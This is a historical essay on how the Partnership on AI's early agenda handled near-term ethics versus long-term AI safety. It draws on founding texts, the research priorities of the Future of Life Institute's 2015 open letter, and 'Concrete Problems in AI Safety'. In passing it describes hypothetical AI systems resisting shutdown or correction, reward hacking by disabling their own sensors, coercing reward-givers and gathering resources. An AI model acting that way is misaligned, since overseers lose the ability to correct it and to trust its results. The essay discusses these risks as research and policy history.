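# Near-term ethics and long-term safety in the Partnership on AI's early agenda

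## How the Partnership on AI began and what was being argued about in 2016

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit through which technology companies, universities and civil-society groups draw up recommended practices for artificial intelligence (AI). Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and Google's London subsidiary DeepMind took a leading part. It has since grown to more than a hundred member organizations.

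The founders proposed to study AI in hospitals and cars, bias in algorithms, the effect of automation on jobs and several related subjects. At the time, some of the best-known people in science and technology were warning that machines might one day become more intelligent than people and escape human control, but the Partnership's agenda did not explicitly mention that possibility.

### Superintelligence and the open letter

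An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People have long thought that intelligent machines might pose a grave danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell list Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to it. The idea gained new force in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that would far surpass human intelligence.

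The argument is that a machine can do harm without malice, because designers give it a goal and leave it to find the means, and it may find means they would never have accepted. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives an example in its *AI FAQ* (2015). If someone had to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco whatever the consequences, closing all the bridges from 5 to 10 in the morning would do it, but nobody could get to work. A person would see that this is absurd, but a machine that optimizes only the stated goal would have no basis for rejecting it. Such a machine would also have an incentive to resist correction, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task. If it is also more intelligent than its makers, they may never get the chance to fix the goal. Dafoe and Russell therefore place the danger in the "unpredictability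 and potential irreversibility" of deploying such a system. Alignment is researchers' term for the work of making a system's behavior match what people intend and value.

By the end of 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had both said publicly that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits but could also end the human race if people deployed it carelessly. In a 2016 Werner Herzog documentary, Musk worried that automated investors might start wars to maximize their profits (Parloff, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, 2016).

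The open letter that the Future of Life Institute circulated in January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much calmer. It has four paragraphs and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its signatories wrote that the potential benefits of AI were huge and that researchers should learn how to reap them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". Their plainest demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted over 70 signatures when it posted the text on 11 January, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more people signed later.

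Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed, as did Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the alarm was overdone. Four of the six people who would represent the companies at the Partnership's launch also signed: Eric Horvitz, Mustafa Suleyman, Yann LeCun and Francesca Rossi. The other two, Ralf Herbrich and Greg Corrado, do not appear in the Future of Life Institute's selection of prominent signatories, but that selection covers only a small part of the full list. The text was so mild that a signature is weak evidence of what anyone thought about extinction.

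In 2016, Etzioni publicly disagreed with Dafoe and Russell, who defended Bostrom, about whether surveys showed that AI experts were worried about superintelligence. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent answered that it would take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was near, and that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" even though he was very worried. They cited Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

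The two results are compatible, because Etzioni had asked about a date and Bostrom about consequences, and people can expect a danger to come late and still think it serious. But Bostrom's figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophe, so it does not show that most leading researchers expected a substantial chance of extinction.

Other researchers preferred to leave the subject out. In September 2016 a Stanford panel published a report on AI and life in 2030, part of a hundred-year study that Horvitz funded. It covered eight areas of city life but not the possibility that machines could surpass and threaten humans. Peter Stone, one of its authors, said the panel had made a conscious decision "not to give credence to this", according to the New York Times article *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

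### Near-term ethics and long-term safety

Near-term ethics means concern with harms from AI systems in use or close to it, such as bias, opaque decisions, lost jobs and accidents. Long-term safety means work to ensure that AI systems far more capable than today's stay under control and act as intended.

The labels suggest that the difference is one of dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions that researchers had offered and found four different questions packed into them:

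- Capabilities: does the problem come from current systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects fall on society now or much further into the future?
- Certainty: how well do researchers understand the problem, and how much of it is speculation?
- Extremity: should researchers attend to harms of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. Biased algorithms like those already in use, for example, might deepen inequality for generations, which makes them near-term by capability and long-term by impact. One definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote counts an issue as near-term if society is "grappling with" it today, and as long-term if it arises only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. By that definition, a problem that exists now and grows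 much worse with better AI is both. Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the labels led Etzioni and Bostrom to talk past each other, when they actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on superhuman AI now.

The longer research agenda that came with the open letter shows the same overlap. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, separated short-term from long-term priorities but used the same four technical headings for both. Verification is about whether engineers built the system correctly, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Security is about keeping intruders from manipulating it, and control is about whether people can still step in once it is running. The short-term examples of control include how a self-driving car hands the wheel back to its driver, while the long-term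 problem is how to design a very capable system that will not try to prevent its own shutdown.

Those problems are related but distinct, so an organization could sincerely promise to work on "safety" or "control" and be referring only to the cars.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Horvitz had helped to measure how the public argument was going. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used the New York Times as a stand-in for public opinion. They searched every article the newspaper had published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million, and kept the roughly 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and marked which of a list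 of hopes and fears it expressed. One of the listed fears was losing control of powerful AI, illustrated by Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that raised the issue of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and worry about AI's effect on jobs had increased sharply in recent years.

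The tripling rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control, which the workers found in thirty years of the newspaper. Because mentions were so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers marked it. When they tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes eliminated the errors but missed about four in ten of the real cases. They also trained a program on the labeled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence, where it found a similar rise. This is decent support for the recent trend, but it cannot confirm the comparison with the 1980s.

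Fear of losing control of AI was therefore growing from a low base, while coverage stayed mostly optimistic. Fear of losing jobs was growing too, so public attention alone does not explain why the Partnership's founders gave jobs a heading but did not name loss of control.

Fast and Horvitz had a practical reason for tracking such worries: "these concerns can translate into regulatory activity with potentially serious repercussions". Their two examples were a call to regulate AI against existential threats and a charge that some algorithms practiced racial profiling, so they saw that both long-term and near-term concerns could lead to regulation.

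### From informal talks to a launch

The Partnership grew out of conversations among research scientists at the five companies. These had gone on for about a year, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), and the idea of a joint nonprofit came up during 2016. On 1 September the New York Times described the talks, citing four people involved who were not authorized to speak publicly. It reported that the researchers were discussing jobs, transportation, warfare and other "more tangible issues" than the existential threat of science fiction. The reporter drew that contrast, and the article quotes no founder making it.

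According to the same article, the organizers modeled the partnership on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organizations work together on free expression and privacy. The article also reports that they wanted a self-policing body, in part because the industry feared that regulators would otherwise step in.

The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, its full name, launched on 28 September 2016 at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists the six founding representatives. Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, and Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became interim co-chairs. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, Rossi studied AI ethics at IBM, Herbrich directed machine learning at Amazon, and Corrado came from Google. DeepMind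 had asked to take part separately from its parent company. The announcement named it separately, but Google and DeepMind shared one board seat, which Parloff reported would go to someone from DeepMind.

These were researchers rather than lobbyists or lawyers. The group published eight tenets, or shared commitments, at the launch. Horvitz felt free to settle the wording for Microsoft, but he told Xconomy, for *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), that other companies seemed to be running "some legal review" of what the words might mean for business. He said that in the end nobody felt the text was a compromise.

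The board was to have ten members, one from each of the five companies and five from universities and nonprofits. At the launch, only the companies had named anyone. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page lists six nonprofit board members as joining in 2017, so company researchers had written the tenets and announced the aims before any independent board member had a vote.

The companies also funded the organization, pledging an undisclosed sum over several years, Xconomy reported. Horvitz promised it would be "fiercely independent." In later years, its money came from grants and from dues paid by for-profit partners.

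The founders' press release, which TelecomTV reprinted as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), states that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". This statement did not restrict lobbying by the companies themselves. Horvitz did expect the Partnership's research to help regulators see where rules for AI might be appropriate.

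*'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft* (The Guardian, 2016) noted that Apple and OpenAI were missing. Horvitz said Apple was enthusiastic and in discussions. (The *About Us* page later counted Apple among the companies that led the founding, while the Partnership's anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, gives only the original five.) OpenAI was a research lab with Musk's backing and $1 billion in funding. Its co-founder Greg Brockman welcomed the launch and looked forward to seeing nonprofits become "first-class members". Suleyman said invitations were going out to many labs, so OpenAI's absence in September 2016 does not show that the founders wanted to keep Musk's concerns out.

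Bostrom and Etzioni, who had been quarreling over superintelligence, also approved of the Partnership. Bostrom told the organizers it was "encouraging that the industry is taking the initiative", and Etzioni looked forward to joining. Because both men approved, it is hard to infer from their endorsements what the founders intended on superintelligence.

### Three explanations of the agenda

The Partnership began in the middle of this argument, and four of its six founding representatives had signed the open letter, but its agenda never named superintelligence. Three views explain this differently. On the displacement view, the Partnership steered industry's response to talk of existential risk toward near-term ethics. On the common-ground view, near-term work was a reasonable priority that also served long-term safety. On the self-regulation view, the important question was who set and enforced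 the rules, whatever the time horizon.

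## What the founding documents say and leave out

The three views are readings of the same few texts: a press release, eight tenets, a list of goals, a letter from the co-chairs, and the thematic pillars (the subject areas that organized the Partnership's work). The Partnership published these over about eight months, not as one founding statement in September 2016, and most of the wording that fits long-term safety appeared in the later texts.

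### When the texts appeared

The launch website, which the blog Ciencia en Canoa reproduced, contained the press release, a page of questions and answers, the eight tenets and three goals. It had no pillars or letter. The press release listed areas for research, including ethics and fairness, transparency and privacy, how people and AI systems work together, and how reliable the technology is. That list resembles the later pillars but has no entry for jobs, hospitals or cars.

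Little had changed four months later, when the Partnership announced on 27 January 2017 that Apple had joined and that the board had six independent members. iClarified's *Apple Joins Partnership on AI as Founding Member* (2017), posted that day, still gives the same three goals. In the announcement, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), the Partnership expected to present its initial research program some time after the board's first meeting on 3 February.

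By April the website opened with a letter from the co-chairs, Horvitz and Suleyman's *Partnership on AI*, and listed four goals in new wording. A copy of the site from that month still has no pillars. The earliest dated list of them comes from 16 May, when the Partnership admitted 22 organizations. Data & Society, a research institute that joined that day, listed seven: the six described below and an unexplained "Special Initiatives". The seventh was gone by the time Heer (2018) listed the pillars for an association of AI researchers. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) presented all seven as part of the Partnership's "initial plan of action".

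The pillars therefore probably date from the spring of 2017. They could be a little older, because the April copy comes from a blogger who may have skipped a page, and because on 16 May the Partnership on AI referred to "our core Thematic Pillars" as if readers already knew them. The January announcement makes a date before February unlikely.

This order matters for the three views. Company researchers wrote the tenets, and an Apple representative said in TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* that Apple had given input as well. By the time the pillars came out, half of the twelve board members were from outside the companies, and the board had recently held a two-day retreat in Chicago. The announcements do not identify who drafted the pillars, so the companies may have written them and the other members may only have agreed. Still, the independent members had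 a chance to object if the pillars steered attention away from superintelligence.

The full wording of the pillars survives in a copy of the Partnership on AI's *About Us* page made several years later. The central sentence of the safety pillar dates from May 2017 or earlier, because the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, quoted it word for word when it joined the Partnership that month. The wording of the other five pillars is harder to date.

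### The tenets

The eight tenets have barely changed since the launch. In short, the founders undertook to:

1. spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible;
2. inform the public and listen to it;
3. study and debate AI's ethical, social, economic and legal effects in the open;
4. make AI research answerable to many kinds of stakeholder;
5. give businesses a voice, so that the concerns of each industry get a hearing;
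6. maximize the benefits of AI and deal with its challenges, by way of five narrower commitments;
7. make the workings of AI systems understandable to people;
8. encourage cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

Most of the tenets concern who should take part in the discussion and on what terms. Requirements for AI systems themselves appear mainly in the tenet on understandable systems and in the five narrower commitments. Four of these commitments cover individual privacy and security, the interests of everyone AI might affect, the social responsibility of researchers, and opposition to uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. The fifth, that AI should be "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and operate "within secure constraints", is the closest the tenets come to safety.

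The tenet on constraints applies to AI systems of any capability, so people worried about superintelligence and makers of parking sensors could both endorse it. The founders did not explain what the constraints would be or who would check them. The tenet on understandable systems is similarly broad. Long-term safety researchers also want to see inside AI systems, but the founders gave a modest reason for it, "for purposes of explaining the technology".

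At the launch, the founders wrote that the Partnership "shares" these tenets. A later version of the page, Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, says that members "endeavor to uphold" them. Neither version includes a penalty for members that don't uphold the tenets.

### The goals and the co-chairs' letter

The Partnership's three goals in 2016 were to support best practices, to create an open platform for discussion, and to advance public understanding. By April 2017 it had added a fourth, to encourage ambitious uses of AI for social benefit. In the same revision it lengthened the list of subjects under best practices. The end of the list changed from trustworthiness, reliability and robustness to "trustworthiness, reliability, containment, safety, and robustness", and the list also gained "security" and "values".

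The founders had mentioned safety in their questions and answers at the launch, but containment was a new subject. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had used the word for a particular long-term problem in the research priorities that the Future of Life Institute attached to its 2015 open letter. They wrote that if nobody works out how to give a very capable system the right goals, or how to keep control of it, it may help to run the system inside a "container" that limits what it can affect. They suggested designing the system and its container together, because a container that could hold any system might be too hard to build.

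A safety researcher reading the revised goals would probably have recognized this meaning. But engineers also speak of containing faults in ordinary software, and the Partnership did not define the term or use it again in the pillars, so its intended meaning is unclear. The term appeared within about three months of the arrival of the independent board members, who included Dario Amodei of OpenAI. That timing suggests that one of them may have proposed it, but the Partnership did not record who did.

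Horvitz and Suleyman addressed their letter to organizations that were thinking of joining. They listed the safety and trustworthiness of AI, its fairness and transparency, and its intended and unintended influences on people, then turned to jobs and to how people would share the wealth that AI creates. They called these problems "concerns, rough edges, and rising challenges". They mentioned the long term only once, when they looked forward to "the long-term dream of mastering the computational science of intelligence", and did not discuss what might go wrong if the dream came true. They left the agenda open, since the partners would decide on the Partnership's activities.

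Neither these texts nor the pillars mention superintelligence, general AI, loss of control or extinction. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), a launch-day post that refers to "challenging ethical issues", doesn't mention them either. Years later, the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Partnership on AI's website included one about the biggest risks from AI. The answer repeats the three groups of concerns from the co-chairs' letter and refers readers to the pillars, which it describes as a set of issues that includes "some of the greatest risks and opportunities". That wording could include other risks, but the answer doesn't name any. The closest thing to a forward look in the launch texts is a plan for educational material on the "current and future likely trajectories" of AI research.

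The founders could have mentioned the long term without alarming anyone. The day after the launch, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the new body in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Partnership on AI* (2016). He discussed bias, opaque algorithms and jobs, much as the founders had, then added that in the longer term it would be prudent to think about safe development and the "risks of long-term advances". His note does not mention killer robots, or extinction outside the center's own name. Fear of sounding sensational is therefore not enough to explain why the founders left out the long term.

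### The six pillars

The first pillar is Safety-Critical AI, meaning AI used where failure can injure or kill. The Partnership's examples were healthcare and transportation. The pillar opens with benefits, including the prevention of "thousands of needless deaths". The Partnership then wrote that where AI supplements or replaces human decisions, people must be sure that it is safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of those it affects. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted this sentence, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. The pillar ends by returning to uses like healthcare and transportation, with a promise to study AI in "safety-critical application areas".

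Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI is about systems that learn from data. The data may contain hidden assumptions and biases, and a system trained on it can reproduce those biases in medicine or criminal justice. The Partnership wanted methods to detect and correct such errors, and systems that can explain their conclusions.

"AI, Labor, and the Economy" covers the jobs that automation will create and destroy. The Partnership hoped to find ways to limit the disruption and share the gains without stifling competition and innovation. Most of these effects had not happened yet, so the Partnership had no general rule against discussing the future.

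Under Collaborations Between People and AI Systems, the examples are a physician who makes a faster diagnosis and a driver who avoids a crash. The research topics include ways to show people how confident a system is, ways to divide work between person and machine, and systems that work with people "to resolve uncertainties about human goals". Researchers in long-term safety were actively studying that last topic in 2016. If a machine is unsure what its user wants, it has a reason to ask, and perhaps to let the user switch it off. But the phrase could also describe a navigation program that asks whether the driver would rather avoid tolls.

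Social and Societal Influences of AI covers privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights. Its main example is software that personalizes information and might manipulate people's opinions, whether or not anyone intended it to. AI and Social Good is about using AI in education, housing, public health and sustainability, and allows for "moonshots", or very ambitious projects.

The large stakes in the six pillars are potential benefits of AI. The moonshots could have "far-reaching impacts", and the only deaths mentioned are ones that AI might prevent.

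Like superintelligence, warfare is a difficult subject without a pillar, although the New York Times had reported that the founders discussed it in their early talks. The nearest text is the tenet against violating international conventions. Autonomous weapons were a near-term issue in 2016, and thousands of people had signed an open letter about them. Whoever wrote the pillars was therefore willing to leave out a contentious near-term subject, which is evidence against any explanation of the omissions that depends only on the time horizon.

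### Sorting the sentences

The safety and collaboration pillars contain most of the wording that fits long-term safety, and they are short enough to examine sentence by sentence. The rule used here has three groups:

- Present uses: the sentence is tied to particular fields or techniques in which people were already applying or testing AI in 2017.
- Any capability level: the sentence has no such tie, and would apply equally to the systems of 2017 and to far more capable ones.
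- Future systems: the sentence would make sense only for systems far more capable than those of 2017.

| Pillar | Sentence, in brief | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI could improve results and cut costs in healthcare and transportation | Present uses |
| Safety | Careful use of pattern recognition, automated decisions and robots could save lives | Present uses |
| Safety | AI that takes over human decisions must be safe, trustworthy and aligned | Any capability level |
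| Safety | The Partnership will study AI in safety-critical application areas | Present uses |
| Collaboration | Systems that extend people's mental abilities are promising | Any capability level |
| Collaboration | AI can help physicians diagnose and drivers avoid crashes | Present uses |
| Collaboration | Research could cover a system's confidence, shared work and unclear human goals | Any capability level |

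Neither the safety pillar nor the collaboration pillar has a sentence specifically about future systems. The safety pillar has three sentences about present uses and one that applies at any level of capability. The collaboration pillar has one sentence about present uses and two that apply at any level.

Two of the classifications are debatable. "Safety-critical application areas" counts as present because the pillar has just given healthcare and transportation as examples, but a generous reader could include anything that AI might one day run. The sentence on pattern recognition and robots could also move to the middle group. If both moved there, the totals would be two, five and none, so the third total is zero either way.

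The Partnership described what AI should be like in terms broad enough for superintelligence, but it committed itself to work only on safety-critical applications. The wording of the two pillars shows this more clearly than the totals do. "We will" occurs only once, in the promise to study safety-critical application areas. The sentence about alignment states a requirement ("we must be sure"), and the sentence about human goals lists "opportunities". A later working group took a wider view, and in its charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), it considered who decides what counts as safe.

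### Two safety agendas of the time

One way to judge whether these omissions were unusual is to compare the founding documents with the 2015 research priorities. The short-term half of the priorities covers much the same ground as the pillars, including which jobs will be automated, what policies might help people who lose work, privacy, and the law and ethics of self-driving cars. It also has an entry on autonomous weapons. The Partnership went further on fairness, because the 2015 priorities have no heading for biased algorithms or explainable systems.

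The long-term half overlaps with the Partnership's texts in three places: containment, aligning a system's values with people's, and uncertainty about what people want. The Future of Life Institute document treats alignment as hard because nobody can write out all human preferences in advance. Even a complete body of law would not be enough, since lawmakers assumed that someone would interpret it sensibly. The document therefore proposes that systems learn what people want, for instance by inferring preferences from behavior, a proposal that overlaps with the Partnership's reference to "uncertainties about human goals".

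The Partnership's texts have nothing on the following long-term items:

- how to verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself;
- how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it;
- how to build a "corrigible" system, meaning one that does not resist shutdown or a change of purpose;
- how to keep a system from gathering resources simply because they are useful for almost any task;
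- whether an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid and sustained self-improvement, could happen.

The founding documents overlap with long-term safety work on what people should want from an AI system. They leave out the ways a very capable system might escape correction, which are the core of the argument about existential risk.

Judging the Partnership by that list alone would be unfair, because many researchers in 2016 thought such problems too speculative. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offered a more practical agenda three months before the launch. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thanked Corrado, among others, for detailed feedback, and he held the Google/DeepMind seat on the board that the Partnership announced in January 2017. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful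 behavior caused by poor design.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces accidents to three sources. The designer may give the system the wrong objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, so the system has to guess from a few samples. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still go wrong while it learns or because its training did not prepare it for what it meets later. The paper draws five research problems from these sources and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

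| Problem | What the robot might do | Nearest wording from the Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | "Aligned with the ethics and preferences" of people affected |
| Reward hacking | Turn off its own vision so that it sees no mess | None |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray cellphone because it can rarely ask whose it is | "Uncertainties about human goals" |
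| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | None, unless "secure constraints" covers it |
| Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | "Robustness", and showing people a system's confidence |

The closest match is on distributional shift, the danger that a system will make confident errors in unfamiliar conditions. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a program that makes a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that no person reviews it. The collaboration pillar covers the same case, since it mentions physicians and how confident a system is. The matches on side effects and oversight are looser, because the Partnership stated only an aim, while the paper described a fault and possible experiments.

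The most telling omission is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designer wanted. By 2016, learning programs were already exploiting bugs in video games to win. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as systems became more capable. They pointed out that if a person supplies the reward, a system could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it. Reward hacking therefore belonged to both near-term ethics and long-term safety, so a preference for present problems or a dislike of speculation does not explain why the Partnership left it out.

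People who took safety seriously could have good reasons to avoid the word "superintelligence". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned superintelligent agents mainly to set them aside, since "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Amodei and colleagues thought practical work on current systems would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. But they set superintelligence aside to focus on technical problems, and the Partnership's texts say little about those either. The pillars have more in common with a list near the end of the paper of related subjects it did not cover, including privacy, fairness, transparency and the economic effects of machine learning.

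The safety pillar contains a requirement and a promise, but no account of how a system might fail to be safe. The pillars are short descriptions for a website, and no one should expect a research program in four sentences. But the fairness pillar is not much longer, at seven sentences, and it identifies a fault (bias in the data), a consequence (systems that repeat the bias) and a remedy (methods to detect and correct it).

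Horvitz and Rossi already knew about long-term concerns, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the difference. Both had given feedback on the 2015 research priorities. Horvitz had also chaired a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI with the computer scientist Bart Selman. Some of its members were skeptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. In his 2014 plan for Stanford's hundred-year study, Horvitz listed "Loss of Control of AI systems" as a subject and asked what research might address "the rise of a dangerous superintelligence". Two years later he was co-chair of the Partnership, and its founding documents contain neither phrase.

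## The view that near-term ethics displaced existential risk

On the displacement view, Horvitz and the other founders left existential risk out of the agenda because they wanted to change the subject, and the Partnership gave them a way to do it. Put as an argument, the view has four premises:

1. The founders thought talk of existential risk was a distraction.
2. They controlled the Partnership's agenda.
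3. The agenda left existential risk out.
4. As a result, attention and legitimacy moved to near-term ethics.

If the first three are true, the founders had a reason to leave existential risk out, were able to do so, and did. That still would not amount to displacement, because a subject missing from one organization's agenda can receive plenty of attention everywhere else.

Nobody seems to have made this argument about the Partnership in full in print, and the people best placed to make it wrote about other subjects. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell criticized LeCun and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for playing down the danger, but he did not discuss the Partnership. Eight days after the launch, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote about the quarrel between the near-term and long-term camps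 without mentioning the Partnership (Baum, 2016). The displacement view is therefore largely an inference from what the founders said on other occasions and how reporters described their plans.

### What the founders said about existential risk

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Suleyman. In June 2015, fifteen months before he became the Partnership's interim co-chair, he told a machine-learning conference in London that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015) reported the talk for the Wall Street Journal. Suleyman said AI would be a powerful tool "that we control and that we direct, whose capabilities we limit", and compared it to washing machines and tractors. He also complained that hype about the threat was hiding what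 AI could do about hunger, global warming and inequality. According to Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*, he spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought people should worry about instead.

Suleyman's comparison of AI with tractors is more revealing than the word "distraction" because it shows he assumed that people would be able to limit a very capable system. Long-term safety researchers doubt this. Unlike a tractor, such a system could have a goal that it would fail to reach if someone switched it off.

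In the full quotation in Mizroch's article, Suleyman used the word "preposterous" about spending time on "consciousness and robot rights". The article's opening, however, reported that Google's researchers found it "preposterous" to talk about AI destroying humanity, which is a different subject.

Horvitz had made similar remarks in January 2015, after winning a prize for his research. He mentioned the worry that people might one day lose control of certain kinds of intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* contrasted his remarks with the warnings from Hawking and Musk, and quoted an essay Horvitz had co-written, which described doomsday scenarios as "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". He was confident because he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they put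 AI systems to use. He was predicting that the problem would be solved, which assumes that someone will work on it.

Horvitz was blunter in November 2017, when the Partnership was a year old. He told Junn (2017), in *Forget killer robots*, that the long-term questions were interesting but were "getting way too much attention right now", and he called the dominance of science fiction "a huge distraction". He thought humanity was far more likely to wipe itself out by other means, and wondered why people had forgotten about nuclear weapons. One of his deepest worries was that AI could make marketing and propaganda more effective by exploiting weaknesses in human thinking. Junn disclosed that Microsoft had paid for her trip to Seattle, and the company might have hoped for reassuring coverage, but Horvitz's views match what he had said in 2015, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant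 them.

The interview also unexpectedly gives some support to the displacement view. Horvitz worried about manipulation, which is one of the main concerns in the Partnership's pillar on social influences. He thought loss of control was unlikely, and no pillar is devoted to it. The agenda followed his priorities, at least on these two subjects.

LeCun was the most dismissive of the three. In a Facebook post of February 2016, he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and said that any risk was decades away. He wrote that it would take a string of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. If somebody did build a malevolent general AI, he argued, other people could build a specialized AI solely to destroy it. He marked the post as not really serious, but he made the same points later that year in a question-and-answer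 session, which City A.M. reported in *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*. He said there that a catastrophe was not impossible, but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He added that the will to dominate is a human trait, and that machines would have it only if people built it in.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that he knew nobody who was worried about malevolent machines, the fear LeCun was arguing against. Luke Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to long-term safety, and he agreed that the risk was probably decades away. He wrote that the actual concern was about goals that harm people incidentally, and he quoted Russell's version of it. Suppose a system chooses values for a set of variables, but its objective depends on only some of them. The system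 will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. In the San Francisco example, the objective covers traffic but leaves out whether anyone gets to work.

Horvitz's 2017 remarks are open to the same reply, since he too saw "no reason why powerful intelligences would be malevolent". So two of the three founders on record rejected a version of the argument that its serious defenders did not hold. This partly supports the first premise, because someone who thinks existential risk means killer robots has an obvious reason to keep it off a sober agenda. It also narrows the premise, because a person can dismiss killer robots and still want to know why a system pursues the wrong objective.

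Suleyman's own sentence is the most direct reply to the premise. He said existential risk distracted people from "the core ethics and safety issues", so he counted safety among the things that deserved more attention. Earlier in 2015, DeepMind's three founders had taken the same position in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), writing that they had long argued that the safety and ethics of AI were "an important topic we should all be thinking about very seriously". They denied that human-level AI was just around the corner and expected the remaining technical problems to occupy "a generation of talented researchers". They thought this delay would give the field time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions that will arise".

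Whether this answers the displacement view depends on what "safety" means. Suleyman's remark in June could refer only to present systems. The essay is harder to read that way, because it connects the safety questions to the long-term development of far more ambitious AI.

DeepMind had also made an ethics and safety board a condition of its sale to Google. That suggests real concern, but more than a year after the sale Google would not disclose who was on the board, and Suleyman would not discuss its powers. He told Mizroch that he had pressed Google's co-founder Larry Page for more openness. The board is hard to count as evidence about long-term safety in particular without knowing what it did.

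Suleyman repeated his complaint eight years later. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) quotes him saying that there are "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, including privacy, bias and facial recognition. But he also wanted to limit "recursive self improvement", meaning AI systems improving themselves, and suggested that governments might license it as they license work with anthrax or nuclear materials. Self-improvement without oversight is the mechanism behind the "intelligence explosion" that long-term researchers feared. So in 2023 Suleyman called existential risk a distraction but still wanted strict control over one of its supposed causes. This is weak evidence of what he thought in 2016, when the technology was very different.

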